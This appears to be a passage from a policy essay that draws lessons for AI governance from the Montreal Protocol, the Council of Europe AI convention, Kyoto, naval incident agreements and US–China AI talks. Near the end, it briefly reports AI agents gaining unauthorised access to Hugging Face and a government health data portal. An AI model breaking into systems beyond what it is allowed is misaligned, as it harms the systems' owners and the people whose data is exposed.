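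The parties were eventually less patient with North Korea. It had promised to produce no HCFCs in 2023 but reported producing nearly 25 tonnes, weighted by the damage they do to ozone. The parties cautioned it three times, and it neither explained the figures nor sent a new plan. In November 2025 they suspended all trade in HCFCs between North Korea and other parties until it complies, the first such suspension under the Protocol. As with the Financial Action Task Force, the harshest measure fell on a country with few allies. The evidence came from North Korea's own reports, and a government that wanted to hide a breach could have reported lower numbers.

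At the same meeting, the parties could not agree on the committee's members and had to hold an extraordinary session in July 2026 to approve them. The Secretariat expects the Protocol's trust fund to drop below its required cash reserve by 2031 if nothing changes.

### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

No country reported the most serious known breach. In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues showed in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions of CFC-11, the second most abundant ozone-depleting gas covered by the Protocol, had risen. They used air measurements from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). A worldwide ban on producing the gas had been in place since 2010, according to NOAA's factsheet *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018).

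CFC-11 concentrations were still falling, but more slowly. *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions* dated the slowdown to 2013. Montzka and colleagues estimated the extra emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, and placed the likely source in eastern Asia. Researchers later used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers still using the gas.

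Scientists and industry disagreed about how much the extra CFC-11 emissions mattered. Ross Salawitch of the University of Maryland told the Associated Press (2018) that they came from "rogue production" that would threaten the ozone layer's recovery if it continued. EFCTC, a European industry group for fluorocarbon producers, put the extra emissions at about 1 percent of the chlorine in the stratosphere and said that even if they continued at that level, they would not significantly affect recovery. The two sides disagreed partly about future effects, because CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years and cheap illegal production could have spread.

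The illegal production of CFC-11 did not spread. The Chinese government inspected foam makers and closed illegal producers, and Montzka (2021) found that two independent measurement networks recorded a much faster decline in CFC-11 concentrations from late 2018 or early 2019. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, between 2018 and 2019. The remaining 52,000 tonnes were close to the level before the increase, and most probably came from old foam and equipment.

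The parties never formally found China in breach. Publicity and pressure on Beijing seem to have been enough, perhaps because private companies had broken the rules and the government had no strong reason to protect them. That fits Chayes and Chayes's view that many breaches come from weak control over industry. The correction took roughly a year, but detection was slower, and emissions had been rising for about five years before the paper appeared.

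Detection also depended on stations that happened to be downwind of the factories. In 2025 the parties set aside $100,000 to evaluate and prepare new monitoring sites in regions with poor coverage. They have a similar problem with HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant, because air measurements still imply higher emissions than countries report.

### Why the Protocol succeeded

Conditions for the Montreal Protocol were unusually favourable. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that further cuts would benefit Americans far more than they cost, even if other countries did nothing. If that was right, the United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, was never in a prisoner's dilemma. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the biggest, DuPont, which could expect to sell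 the replacements, supported international limits from 1986.

Cheap substitutes explain less of the Montreal Protocol's success than they seem to, because the agreement was partly responsible for their low cost. In 1987 companies had no good replacement for CFCs in many uses, and some of those in development were expensive. The protocol's deadlines gave companies a reason to look for alternatives. Electronics manufacturers, for example, had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent, and found that they could use water-based cleaners or change the process so that the boards needed no cleaning.

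American interest and the small number of producers largely explain the 1987 text. They explain less well why China and India joined, since both had growing refrigerator industries and less money to convert them. The trade limits and the Fund are a more likely reason. But governments may have accepted strong rules only because they expected compliance to be cheap, the same selection problem that arises with enforcement clauses in other treaties.

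The Kigali Amendment partly tests this design, because it applies the same institutions to a climate problem. Governments have agreed to binding cuts and most have ratified them, which counts in the design's favour. However, HFCs, like the chemicals the Protocol first controlled, have replacements and fairly few producers. Jehn (2026) argues that the Protocol's lessons are not straightforward to apply to climate change in general. Most plausibly, favourable conditions made the first agreement possible, and the institutions let governments tighten and extend it much faster than they could have by negotiating a new treaty each time.

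### How far the comparison with AI goes

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | The most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | Perhaps a dozen leading developers, mostly in the United States and China |
| Measuring the danger | Air samples, which need no consent from the producer | Tests, which usually need the developer's consent |
| Substitutes | Found for nearly all uses | None with the same abilities that is known to be safe |
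| Military value | Low, apart from fire suppression in aircraft, ships and tanks | High |
| Pace of change | The same few molecules for decades | New models every few months |

Writers on AI have drawn different lessons from this history. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes a worldwide moratorium on unauthorised advanced models, cites the shift from CFCs to safer HFCs as a precedent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also suggests that AI governance could borrow from the Protocol, particularly its technology transfer and financial help. But it credits the Protocol's success to scientific consensus, available alternatives and cost-sharing. It warns that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate effects on competition.

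The most encouraging point is that few developers produce the largest models. This is less encouraging once a developer releases a model that anyone can copy, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* is right that the actors are varied if they include everyone who adapts and deploys these systems.

Substitutes are a harder problem than the MAGIC proposal suggests. People who buy refrigerators do not care which gas keeps their food cold, but governments and companies that want the most capable model want the capability itself, which is also the source of much of the danger. The proposal would leave most current AI development alone, and narrower systems could replace advanced ones for many purposes, though probably not for a military that fears falling behind. The HFCs that replaced ozone-depleting gases are also an awkward precedent, since governments later had to negotiate the Kigali Amendment to reduce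 them.

The largest difference between the Montreal Protocol and an AI agreement may be measurement. NOAA could find illegal CFC-11 production by sampling ordinary air, without entering a factory or asking China. No equivalent exists for a model that a company runs internally, so an AI agreement would rely much more on honest reports. The CFC-11 case shows that reports can miss a lot.

Several parts of the Protocol do not depend on such conditions. Governments could require a report from every developer each year and publish the names of those that send none. They could set up a committee that offers help before it considers penalties, and a fund that pays for testing staff in poorer countries. They could also copy the adjustment procedure for technical matters, such as the list of tests that developers must run. The waiting periods before and after a meeting would have to be shorter than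 the Protocol's, which add up to a year.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that Maas and Villalobos recommend the same two-step structure for AI, a framework convention followed by protocols, because separate treaties on each issue could fragment the law. Cass-Beggs and others have listed nine possible protocols for such a convention. The Vienna Convention is a useful precedent, but it would have done little for the ozone layer without the Montreal Protocol. The Antarctic ozone hole and American pressure helped negotiators reach that second step.

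Binding majority votes would be much harder to copy for limits on the strongest AI models, since neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on a technology with military uses. The Protocol's trade limits would also be hard to copy. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) praises the Protocol's mix of incentives and penalties as a way to influence states with very different priorities, but in AI only a few governments control anything worth withholding. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to CFCs, because they are physical goods from a handful of suppliers. But a country cut off from new chips could keep using the ones it had, whereas a refrigerator factory needed a new supply of CFCs every year.

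## Why neither a treaty nor a permanent body guarantees results

People who find AI declarations too weak usually ask for a binding treaty or a permanent body. The Montreal Protocol is a binding treaty with a permanent office. By late 2026, the Council of Europe had a binding convention on AI, and China and 28 other states had agreed to found a permanent AI organisation in Shanghai.

### What the Council of Europe's convention requires

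The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires governments that join to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. They must have adequate rules on transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content, and ensure that somebody is accountable for harm. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get information about it and challenge its decisions.

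Most of these duties in the Council of Europe treaty (2024) begin with the words "adopt or maintain", so a government whose laws already meet the standard can comply without changing them. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who thought the principles were so broad and full of caveats that they raised serious questions about enforcement.

The treaty does not cover national defence. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these respect international law. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt unless testing could interfere with people's rights. The treaty would therefore mostly not cover a powerful model still in a developer's laboratory.

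Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, used interviews to reconstruct how the exemptions came about. The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments that abuse human rights could not join without accepting limits. The European Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU member states had insisted on keeping security out of their own AI Act, so the treaty exempts it. The Commission also wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default, but the United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, would accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors, and it secured an exemption for other companies.

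The treaty requires every party to "address" the risks from private companies and declare how it will do so, which is a little stricter than Hoxtell's description of companies as excluded unless a government opts in. A party can apply the treaty's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. Because each party chooses what its duty requires, it would be hard to prove that a government had broken that duty.

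Many European governments knowingly accepted a weaker text because they thought broad participation was worth it. So far this looks like a poor bargain. Negotiators softened the rules on companies largely to keep the United States in, and Hoxtell now considers it highly unlikely that the Trump administration will ratify. Companies seem to have lost interest early. Their attendance at the plenary meetings fell considerably after the July 2023 draft, by which time they expected few new obligations.

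### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

Signing the convention does not make a state a party to it. At least five signatories, including three members of the Council of Europe, have to ratify the convention before it can enter into force. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. Even if the other four ratifications had come the next day, the convention would not have entered into force until 1 February 2027. It was therefore not in force in December 2026, although some websites describe it as if it were.

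The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from member states, fifteen of which have signed. Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay could bring the treaty into force by ratifying it, though none of them has a leading AI developer. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, could not enter into force until most of the large consumers of ozone-depleting substances had ratified it.

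Until then there can be no Conference of the Parties, where members would discuss how to interpret and apply the treaty, exchange information and consider amendments. Each party would have to send the conference a report within two years of joining. The conference could not fine anyone or issue binding judgments, but it might develop shared expectations of what the treaty's vague duties mean. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, suggests that this possibility is one reason governments are hesitating. A more ordinary reason is that ratification can require a vote in parliament and new domestic laws.

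Portfolio cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who argues that the convention is "expressive hard law" because governments gain a reputation for supporting a binding AI treaty when they sign, although the institutions that would hold them to it do not yet exist. Signing has some legal effect, because under the general law of treaties a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. But the duties in this convention are so general that only fairly extreme conduct would defeat them.

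The delay is not unusual. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention had the same threshold and took more than two and a half years to enter into force, from November 2001 to July 2004. It now has around 80 parties, including the United States. The AI convention could also gain many parties after a slow start, though the cybercrime convention was immediately useful to police forces because it helps them get electronic evidence from other countries.

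The AI convention requires almost nothing new of the EU, its only ratifier so far. The EU declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies through the AI Act, which it had already passed. The depth of cooperation is therefore close to zero by the measure that Downs and colleagues proposed. The convention may still matter if the EU comes under pressure to weaken the Act further, because opponents of the change could argue that it would break an international obligation.

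The most practical product of the Council of Europe's AI work is HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system affects people's rights. It does not depend on ratification of the treaty and is open to countries that have not signed it. Hoxtell reports that a training session on HUDERIA in June 2025 drew 100 participants from 30 countries. It is uncertain how much of this work the Council can afford, because its budget has been tight since it expelled Russia in 2022.

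### Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol

Even a treaty in force, with exact targets and a penalty, can fail to stop a government from leaving. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Canada ratified it in December 2002 and agreed to cut its emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level for the period 2008 to 2012. By 2010 they were roughly 17 percent above the 1990 level.

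Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit could cover the excess by buying credits abroad. If it did not buy enough, it had to make up the remainder in the next commitment period with 30 percent added, and it lost the right to sell credits. In December 2011 Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, estimated that compliance would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars and announced that the country would withdraw. The protocol required one year's notice, so Canada ceased to be a party on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the commitment period ended, and never faced the penalty.

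A simple inequality shows why a heavier penalty might not have helped. Let *c* be the cost of complying, *F* the penalty for a breach and *L* what the country loses by leaving. A country that can leave before the penalty applies will never pay more than the smaller of *F* and *L*, so it has a material reason to comply only if

c ≤ min(F, L).

If *L* is small, raising *F* changes nothing. Canada faced criticism for leaving the Kyoto Protocol, but no trade restrictions. *L* is much larger under the Montreal Protocol because it restricts trade with non-parties.

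Canada had other reasons to leave. The United States, its largest trading partner, never ratified Kyoto, so Canadian firms would have faced costs that their main competitors did not. By contrast, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (2016) that all 36 countries that took part fully had met their targets, nine of them with the help of credits. But many eastern European targets were easy to meet, since heavy industry there had collapsed after 1990, and the 2008 financial crisis reduced emissions almost everywhere.

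A party could leave the AI convention even more quickly than Kyoto, because it needs to give only about three months' notice. A government that expected harsh criticism at the Conference of the Parties could withdraw before the meeting. It would lose some standing as a defender of human rights, but no market, money or technology.

### How often international organisations die

Creating a permanent organisation is the other common remedy. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2020) found that many such bodies close, although diplomats often assume that they almost never do. Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra's *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (2021) examined why some last longer than others. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) looked at whether the surviving organisations do any work.

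| Study | Sample | Measure | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 intergovernmental organisations, 1815–2015 | Whether the organisation still exists | More than a third had died |
| Debre and Dijkstra | 150 international organisations, 1815–2014 | How long each survived, compared with its design | Those with larger secretariats survived longer; no other design feature had a significant effect |
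| Gray | International economic organisations, many of them regional trade bodies | Whether each is active, dead or a "zombie" | About 52 percent active, 38 percent zombies, 10 percent dead |

The first figure overstates failure, because some organisations close when a better one replaces them. The League of Nations dissolved itself in 1946, and the new United Nations took over much of its technical work.

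Debre and Dijkstra think that a large staff helps an organisation adapt when governments lose interest or a crisis hits. The relationship could also run the other way, since governments hire more people for organisations they value and would have kept anyway. Debre and Dijkstra also found that flexibility clauses, which let members adjust or suspend their duties, made no detectable difference to survival. This is a little surprising, because negotiators include such clauses to help an agreement survive shocks.

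A large staff also has its own reasons to keep an organisation open, whether or not it is useful. Gray calls an organisation a zombie if it holds meetings and pays salaries but makes little progress towards its goals. Excluding dead organisations, about 42 percent of those in her sample were zombies. Gray attributes much of the difference between zombies and functioning organisations to whether they can attract capable staff and whether those staff have the freedom to act.

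Her figures may not apply directly to AI, because some regional trade bodies link countries that trade little with each other and so had less to do from the start. An AI body would have plenty of work, but nobody could tell from its headquarters or meeting schedule whether it was doing any. Anyone who judged organisations by whether they survived would count it as a success either way.

### Two forums that keep meeting

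The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where 65 states negotiate arms treaties, is a well-known example of a body that continues without producing results. It can meet for up to 24 weeks a year. It and its predecessors negotiated several of the main weapons treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the conference has not produced one since it worked on the nuclear test ban in 1996.

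Every member has a veto, including over the programme of work. India vetoed the test-ban text, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. Members agreed in 1995 to negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, but Pakistan has blocked those talks for most of the time since 2009 because it fears a ban on new production would leave India with a permanent advantage.

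The veto alone cannot explain this record, since the conference had the same rule when it finished the chemical treaty in 1992. The Cold War had just ended, and the great powers wanted an agreement. That success is also the best argument for keeping the conference open. Its members had worked on chemical weapons throughout the 1980s without reaching an agreement, and when relations improved they had a detailed draft ready.

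Supporters of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, can make a similar argument. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, and they set up a formal group of experts that first met in 2017. In 2019 governments agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. In 2023 they told the group to draft the elements of an agreement by the end of 2026, and they have reportedly now extended the talks to 2028.

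This group, too, works by consensus, so a few governments can hold up a text in Geneva even when a large majority wants to move faster. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold additional consultations in New York, with only Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Delegates have narrowed some disagreements over definitions and human control, which would help in any later negotiation. Meanwhile, armies have been buying and using increasingly autonomous weapons, so the rules that the group eventually proposes may be harder to accept than they would have been in 2017.

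### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) are combining the two remedies by creating a permanent body through a treaty. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organization in July 2025. *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* (Outlook Business) described it at the time as already launched, but no country formally announced that it would join until the following summer, according to *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (The Next Web, 2026).

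On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African countries and a dozen Asian ones. Fudan University (2026) reported that Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, reported a total of 37 by early August in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe's convention, so governments evidently do not have to choose between the two.

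China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The Greek technology site Infocom says WAICO aims to promote international cooperation and governance and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. These aims are so general that it would be hard to show a member had broken them. WAICO could adopt more precise rules later, but its members would first have to agree on them.

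The World AI Cooperation Organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai. SESEC reported in August that it was still settling its leadership and governance. It is also unclear who will fund it, how members will vote and whether the agreement has entered into force. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) dates its formal establishment to the signing ceremony, but the Council of Europe's experience shows that a treaty can gather signatures for years before it takes effect.

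Supporters present WAICO as the first intergovernmental body on inclusive AI development that any sovereign state can join. They contrast it with American export controls on advanced chips. The original proposal offered training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, which many poorer countries want. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, only governments ranked building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

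China can provide much of this without WAICO. The day after the ceremony, President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for developing countries, which did not require a new treaty. WAICO would add something if its members could help decide who gets the training, which models they share and how safe those models must be. Whether they can depends on the voting rules and the budget. If China pays for nearly everything, the other members may find it hard to refuse what China wants, even with equal votes.

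Critics' main fear is political. Outlook Business interprets WAICO as a bid to challenge American influence over AI rules, and Tanner and colleagues think China wants to build an alternative institutional structure. If so, two groups of countries could adopt competing standards for testing models, and evaluators in one group might not accept the other's results. It is too early to tell whether this will happen. WAICO has not published a standard, and in his Shanghai speech Xi called for keeping AI under human control, which Western governments also say they want.

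WAICO will probably survive for some time, because China has invested its prestige in the organisation and can afford to fund it. Shanghai has plenty of engineers, which should help with the recruitment that Gray considers important. The staff's freedom to act is more doubtful. WAICO would show its independence convincingly if it tested a leading Chinese model and published results that the developer did not like.

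### When legal form and permanence help

A treaty is most useful when an agreement needs powers that a voluntary text cannot give. Inspectors may need a right to enter a laboratory, and an office that handles companies' secrets may need legal protection against being forced to disclose them. A treaty can also lead a parliament to put a promise into domestic law, where courts can apply it. The Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding but has no inspectors, so it gives governments little help in finding violations.

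A treaty also makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly. Canada had to give written notice and wait a year, during which people at home and abroad could criticize its decision. The governments at Seoul could drop their plan for AI risk thresholds without a formal withdrawal.

Permanent bodies are most useful for work that has to continue between political meetings, such as collecting reports or training inspectors. They do not always need a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, operates without one. Staff cannot make up for a basic disagreement among members, especially where each member has a veto. For AI, a permanent office could probably maintain shared tests well. It would be much less likely to get the United States and China to accept a limit on training if either government opposed one.

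A weak body may also make it harder to create a better one. Ministries have few AI specialists, and each forum takes up some of their time. Governments that dislike a proposal can say that an existing forum should deal with it first, knowing that forum is blocked. The proposed ban on producing nuclear material for weapons has stalled this way. Several nuclear powers insisted for years that it be negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, so moving the talks would have risked losing the states whose production mattered most.

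Governments sometimes negotiate outside an existing treaty when progress under it is too slow. Canada, Norway and other countries did this when talks on anti-personnel mines under the convention on conventional weapons frustrated them, and they signed a separate ban in 1997. Most of the world has joined, and countries have destroyed tens of millions of mines, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The ban was worth having without them because many smaller armies also used mines. The absence of the United States and China would do much more damage to an agreement on the most advanced AI, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

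The founders of an AI body could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start that a majority of members may move the subject to another forum if the body has no draft by a certain date. The autonomous-weapons talks had a deadline, the end of 2026, but no rule for what happened if they missed it, so the members could set a later one.

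## What rival powers have managed to sustain

The US and Soviet navies kept a joint safety agreement working for almost two decades of the Cold War, although neither country would have let other states outvote it on military matters. The two navies ran the agreement themselves, and it required much less of them than a limit on AI training would.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, partly to gather intelligence and partly to intimidate. Captains cut across each other's bows, and pilots flew low over the other side's decks. In May 1967 the US destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past the US carrier *Essex*. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the commander of the Soviet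 navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

The agreement governs how ships and aircraft behave near each other, but it does not limit weapons or close any part of the ocean to either navy. A ship that follows another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects near them. Each side gives three to five days' notice of dangerous activity on the high seas. The Soviet side wanted fixed minimum distances, but the navies never agreed on the numbers. The agreement does not cover submerged submarines, one of which collided with the US carrier *Kitty Hawk* in March 1984.

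Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, if a captain broke a rule, the US or Soviet navy could complain through its attaché in the other's capital. The navies exchanged information about collisions and other incidents, and once a year a delegation led by an admiral travelled to the other capital to review them, often with photographs and film. These meetings attracted little publicity, so neither side had much reason to make speeches. The officers who attended belonged to the same navies as the captains and could have a reckless one disciplined. The agreement renews itself every three years unless one party gives six months' notice, so keeping it doesn't require a vote.

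By US Navy accounts, there were more than 100 serious incidents a year between the US and Soviet navies in the late 1960s, and about 40 potentially dangerous ones between mid-1982 and mid-1983. The Soviet fleet was sailing further from home by then, which should have produced more encounters. But the two counts may not have used the same definition, and Soviet captains had also gained experience. Sean Lynn-Jones's *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) gives the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement much of the credit. That seems reasonable, though there is no comparable pair of navies without an agreement to check it against.

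The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted through several crises. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, about 150 American and Soviet ships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious collision. The two navies' annual meetings under the agreement continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when Washington cut many other contacts, and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. A dispute over a Soviet sentry's killing of an American officer delayed the 1985 meeting.

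The worst later clash came in February 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two US warships in the Black Sea. The Soviet government regarded those waters as its own and objected to the Americans' presence. Safe-distance rules could not settle that dispute, which the two governments resolved the following year with a joint statement on the right of passage.

The navies had some advantages that AI regulators lack. A crew knows at once when another ship comes too close, and can respond in kind the same day. Quick detection makes restraint much easier to sustain in a repeated game. Neither navy wanted to lose a ship by accident, so keeping a safe distance was closer to a coordination problem than limiting the number of ships would have been.

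### The US–China maritime agreement

The United States and China signed the looser Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It provides for annual talks and working groups on safety at sea but contains no rules of conduct for ships or aircraft.

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. American diplomats later recalled that Chinese officials did not answer their calls in the first hours. The two militaries did not hold a special meeting under their maritime agreement until September. China has also suspended military talks several times, often over US arms sales to Taiwan. It cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in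 April 2024.

A lack of rules cannot fully explain the difference. In 2014 the US and Chinese defence ministries adopted non-binding rules for encounters at sea, and they added rules for aircraft a year later. The Pentagon still counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of US aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

A better explanation is that the United States and China want different things. American and Soviet ships watched each other all over the world, so both navies gained from making this safer. Most encounters between the US and Chinese militaries happen near China, whose government wants the American patrols to stop, and safer patrols would be easier for the United States to continue. The Chinese government is also willing to call off military talks in protest, whereas Washington and Moscow usually protected their navies' meetings from other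 disputes. Some Americans were also wary of a closer copy of the 1972 agreement. The naval lawyer Raul Pedrozo argued in 2012 that it would give China's navy the same standing as the Soviet navy.

### The 1963 hotline

A communication channel can be useful even without rules of conduct. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so the next year the two governments set up a direct teletype link. Each agreed to maintain its own end and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but neither has to send a message or explain its conduct.

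President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the US intelligence ship *Liberty*. He told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft American carriers had sent towards the ship were not joining the war. Operators send test messages every hour so they can find faults before a crisis.

The other side might not answer a call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

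### From Geneva to an AI incident channel

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to restrict a technology as a trap.

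Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* blames a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. But the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists China's science and industry ministries among the participants, so the mismatch may have been more about who led each delegation. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China wanted the talks partly to steady the wider relationship, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

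No second round of talks followed Geneva for more than two years. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi affirmed in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it. The statement does not rule out AI in early-warning systems, for example, and includes no way to check what either side does.

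Sullivan said he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but that it showed little interest until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. During President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing that May, he and Xi agreed to an official dialogue, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed a few days later.

The first dialogue took place in September, alongside trade consultations. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it. At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue by November.

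### What the two governments announced in November 2026

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and their governments described the results differently.

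| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence Dialogue"; the White House claimed an agreement to use the term | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Incident channel | Direct alerts about serious incidents | A channel for AI incidents |
| Safeguards | Trump announced "joint guardrails" | Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks |
| Human control | Bessent reported an agreement on military decisions | Xi said AI should always remain under human control |

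The military agreement is the most important of these claims and the hardest to define. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent refers first to human involvement in "any military decisions" and then only to "major" operations. These are very different commitments, since armies already use AI for many minor decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither version appeared in a written statement after the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese account, quotes a general principle that would also cover civilian AI.

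The guardrails are even vaguer. Trump told reporters in Shenzhen that he and Xi had not discussed what minimum safeguards would mean, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. When he announced the guardrails at the White House the next day, he did not say who would write them or by when.

United Daily News reported that the next dialogue would be on 27 November and that the two countries were preparing for it through their trade-talks mechanism. It is unclear whether the meeting took place that day or whether it settled any details of the channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

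### What should trigger a message

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that the two countries would likely use the channel if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either one. Recent cases make this plausible. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said one of them had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

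A government whose developers have lost control of an agent may still prefer to stay silent, because a warning reveals a weakness. Let *p* be the chance that the other government notices the incident and takes it for a deliberate attack, *L* the damage that this mistake would do to the first government, and *c* the cost of disclosure. If a warning would prevent the mistake, it is worth sending when

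pL > c.

If disclosing an incident would do a government 1 unit of harm and mistaken retaliation would do it 50, the government should send a warning whenever silence carries more than a 2 percent chance of such retaliation. The risk would probably be that high for an agent inside a foreign power grid, but not for a near miss in a laboratory, since the other government might never hear of it. The channel should therefore work best for incidents that cross a border, even without a penalty for silence.

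Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out aims for the November AI talks between China and the US in an article that Wallstreetcn republished as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wants the two governments to define major risks, decide which incidents they must report and how quickly, and agree on what happens if one fails to report. It argues that regulators need a record of cases to learn how the risks develop. Such a record would have to include near misses, which governments have the least reason to disclose.

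Triolo thinks both governments first need domestic rules that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. California's normal 15-day reporting deadline is much too long for a channel meant to prevent retaliation, unless developers voluntarily alert federal officials sooner.

### Two positions on global governance

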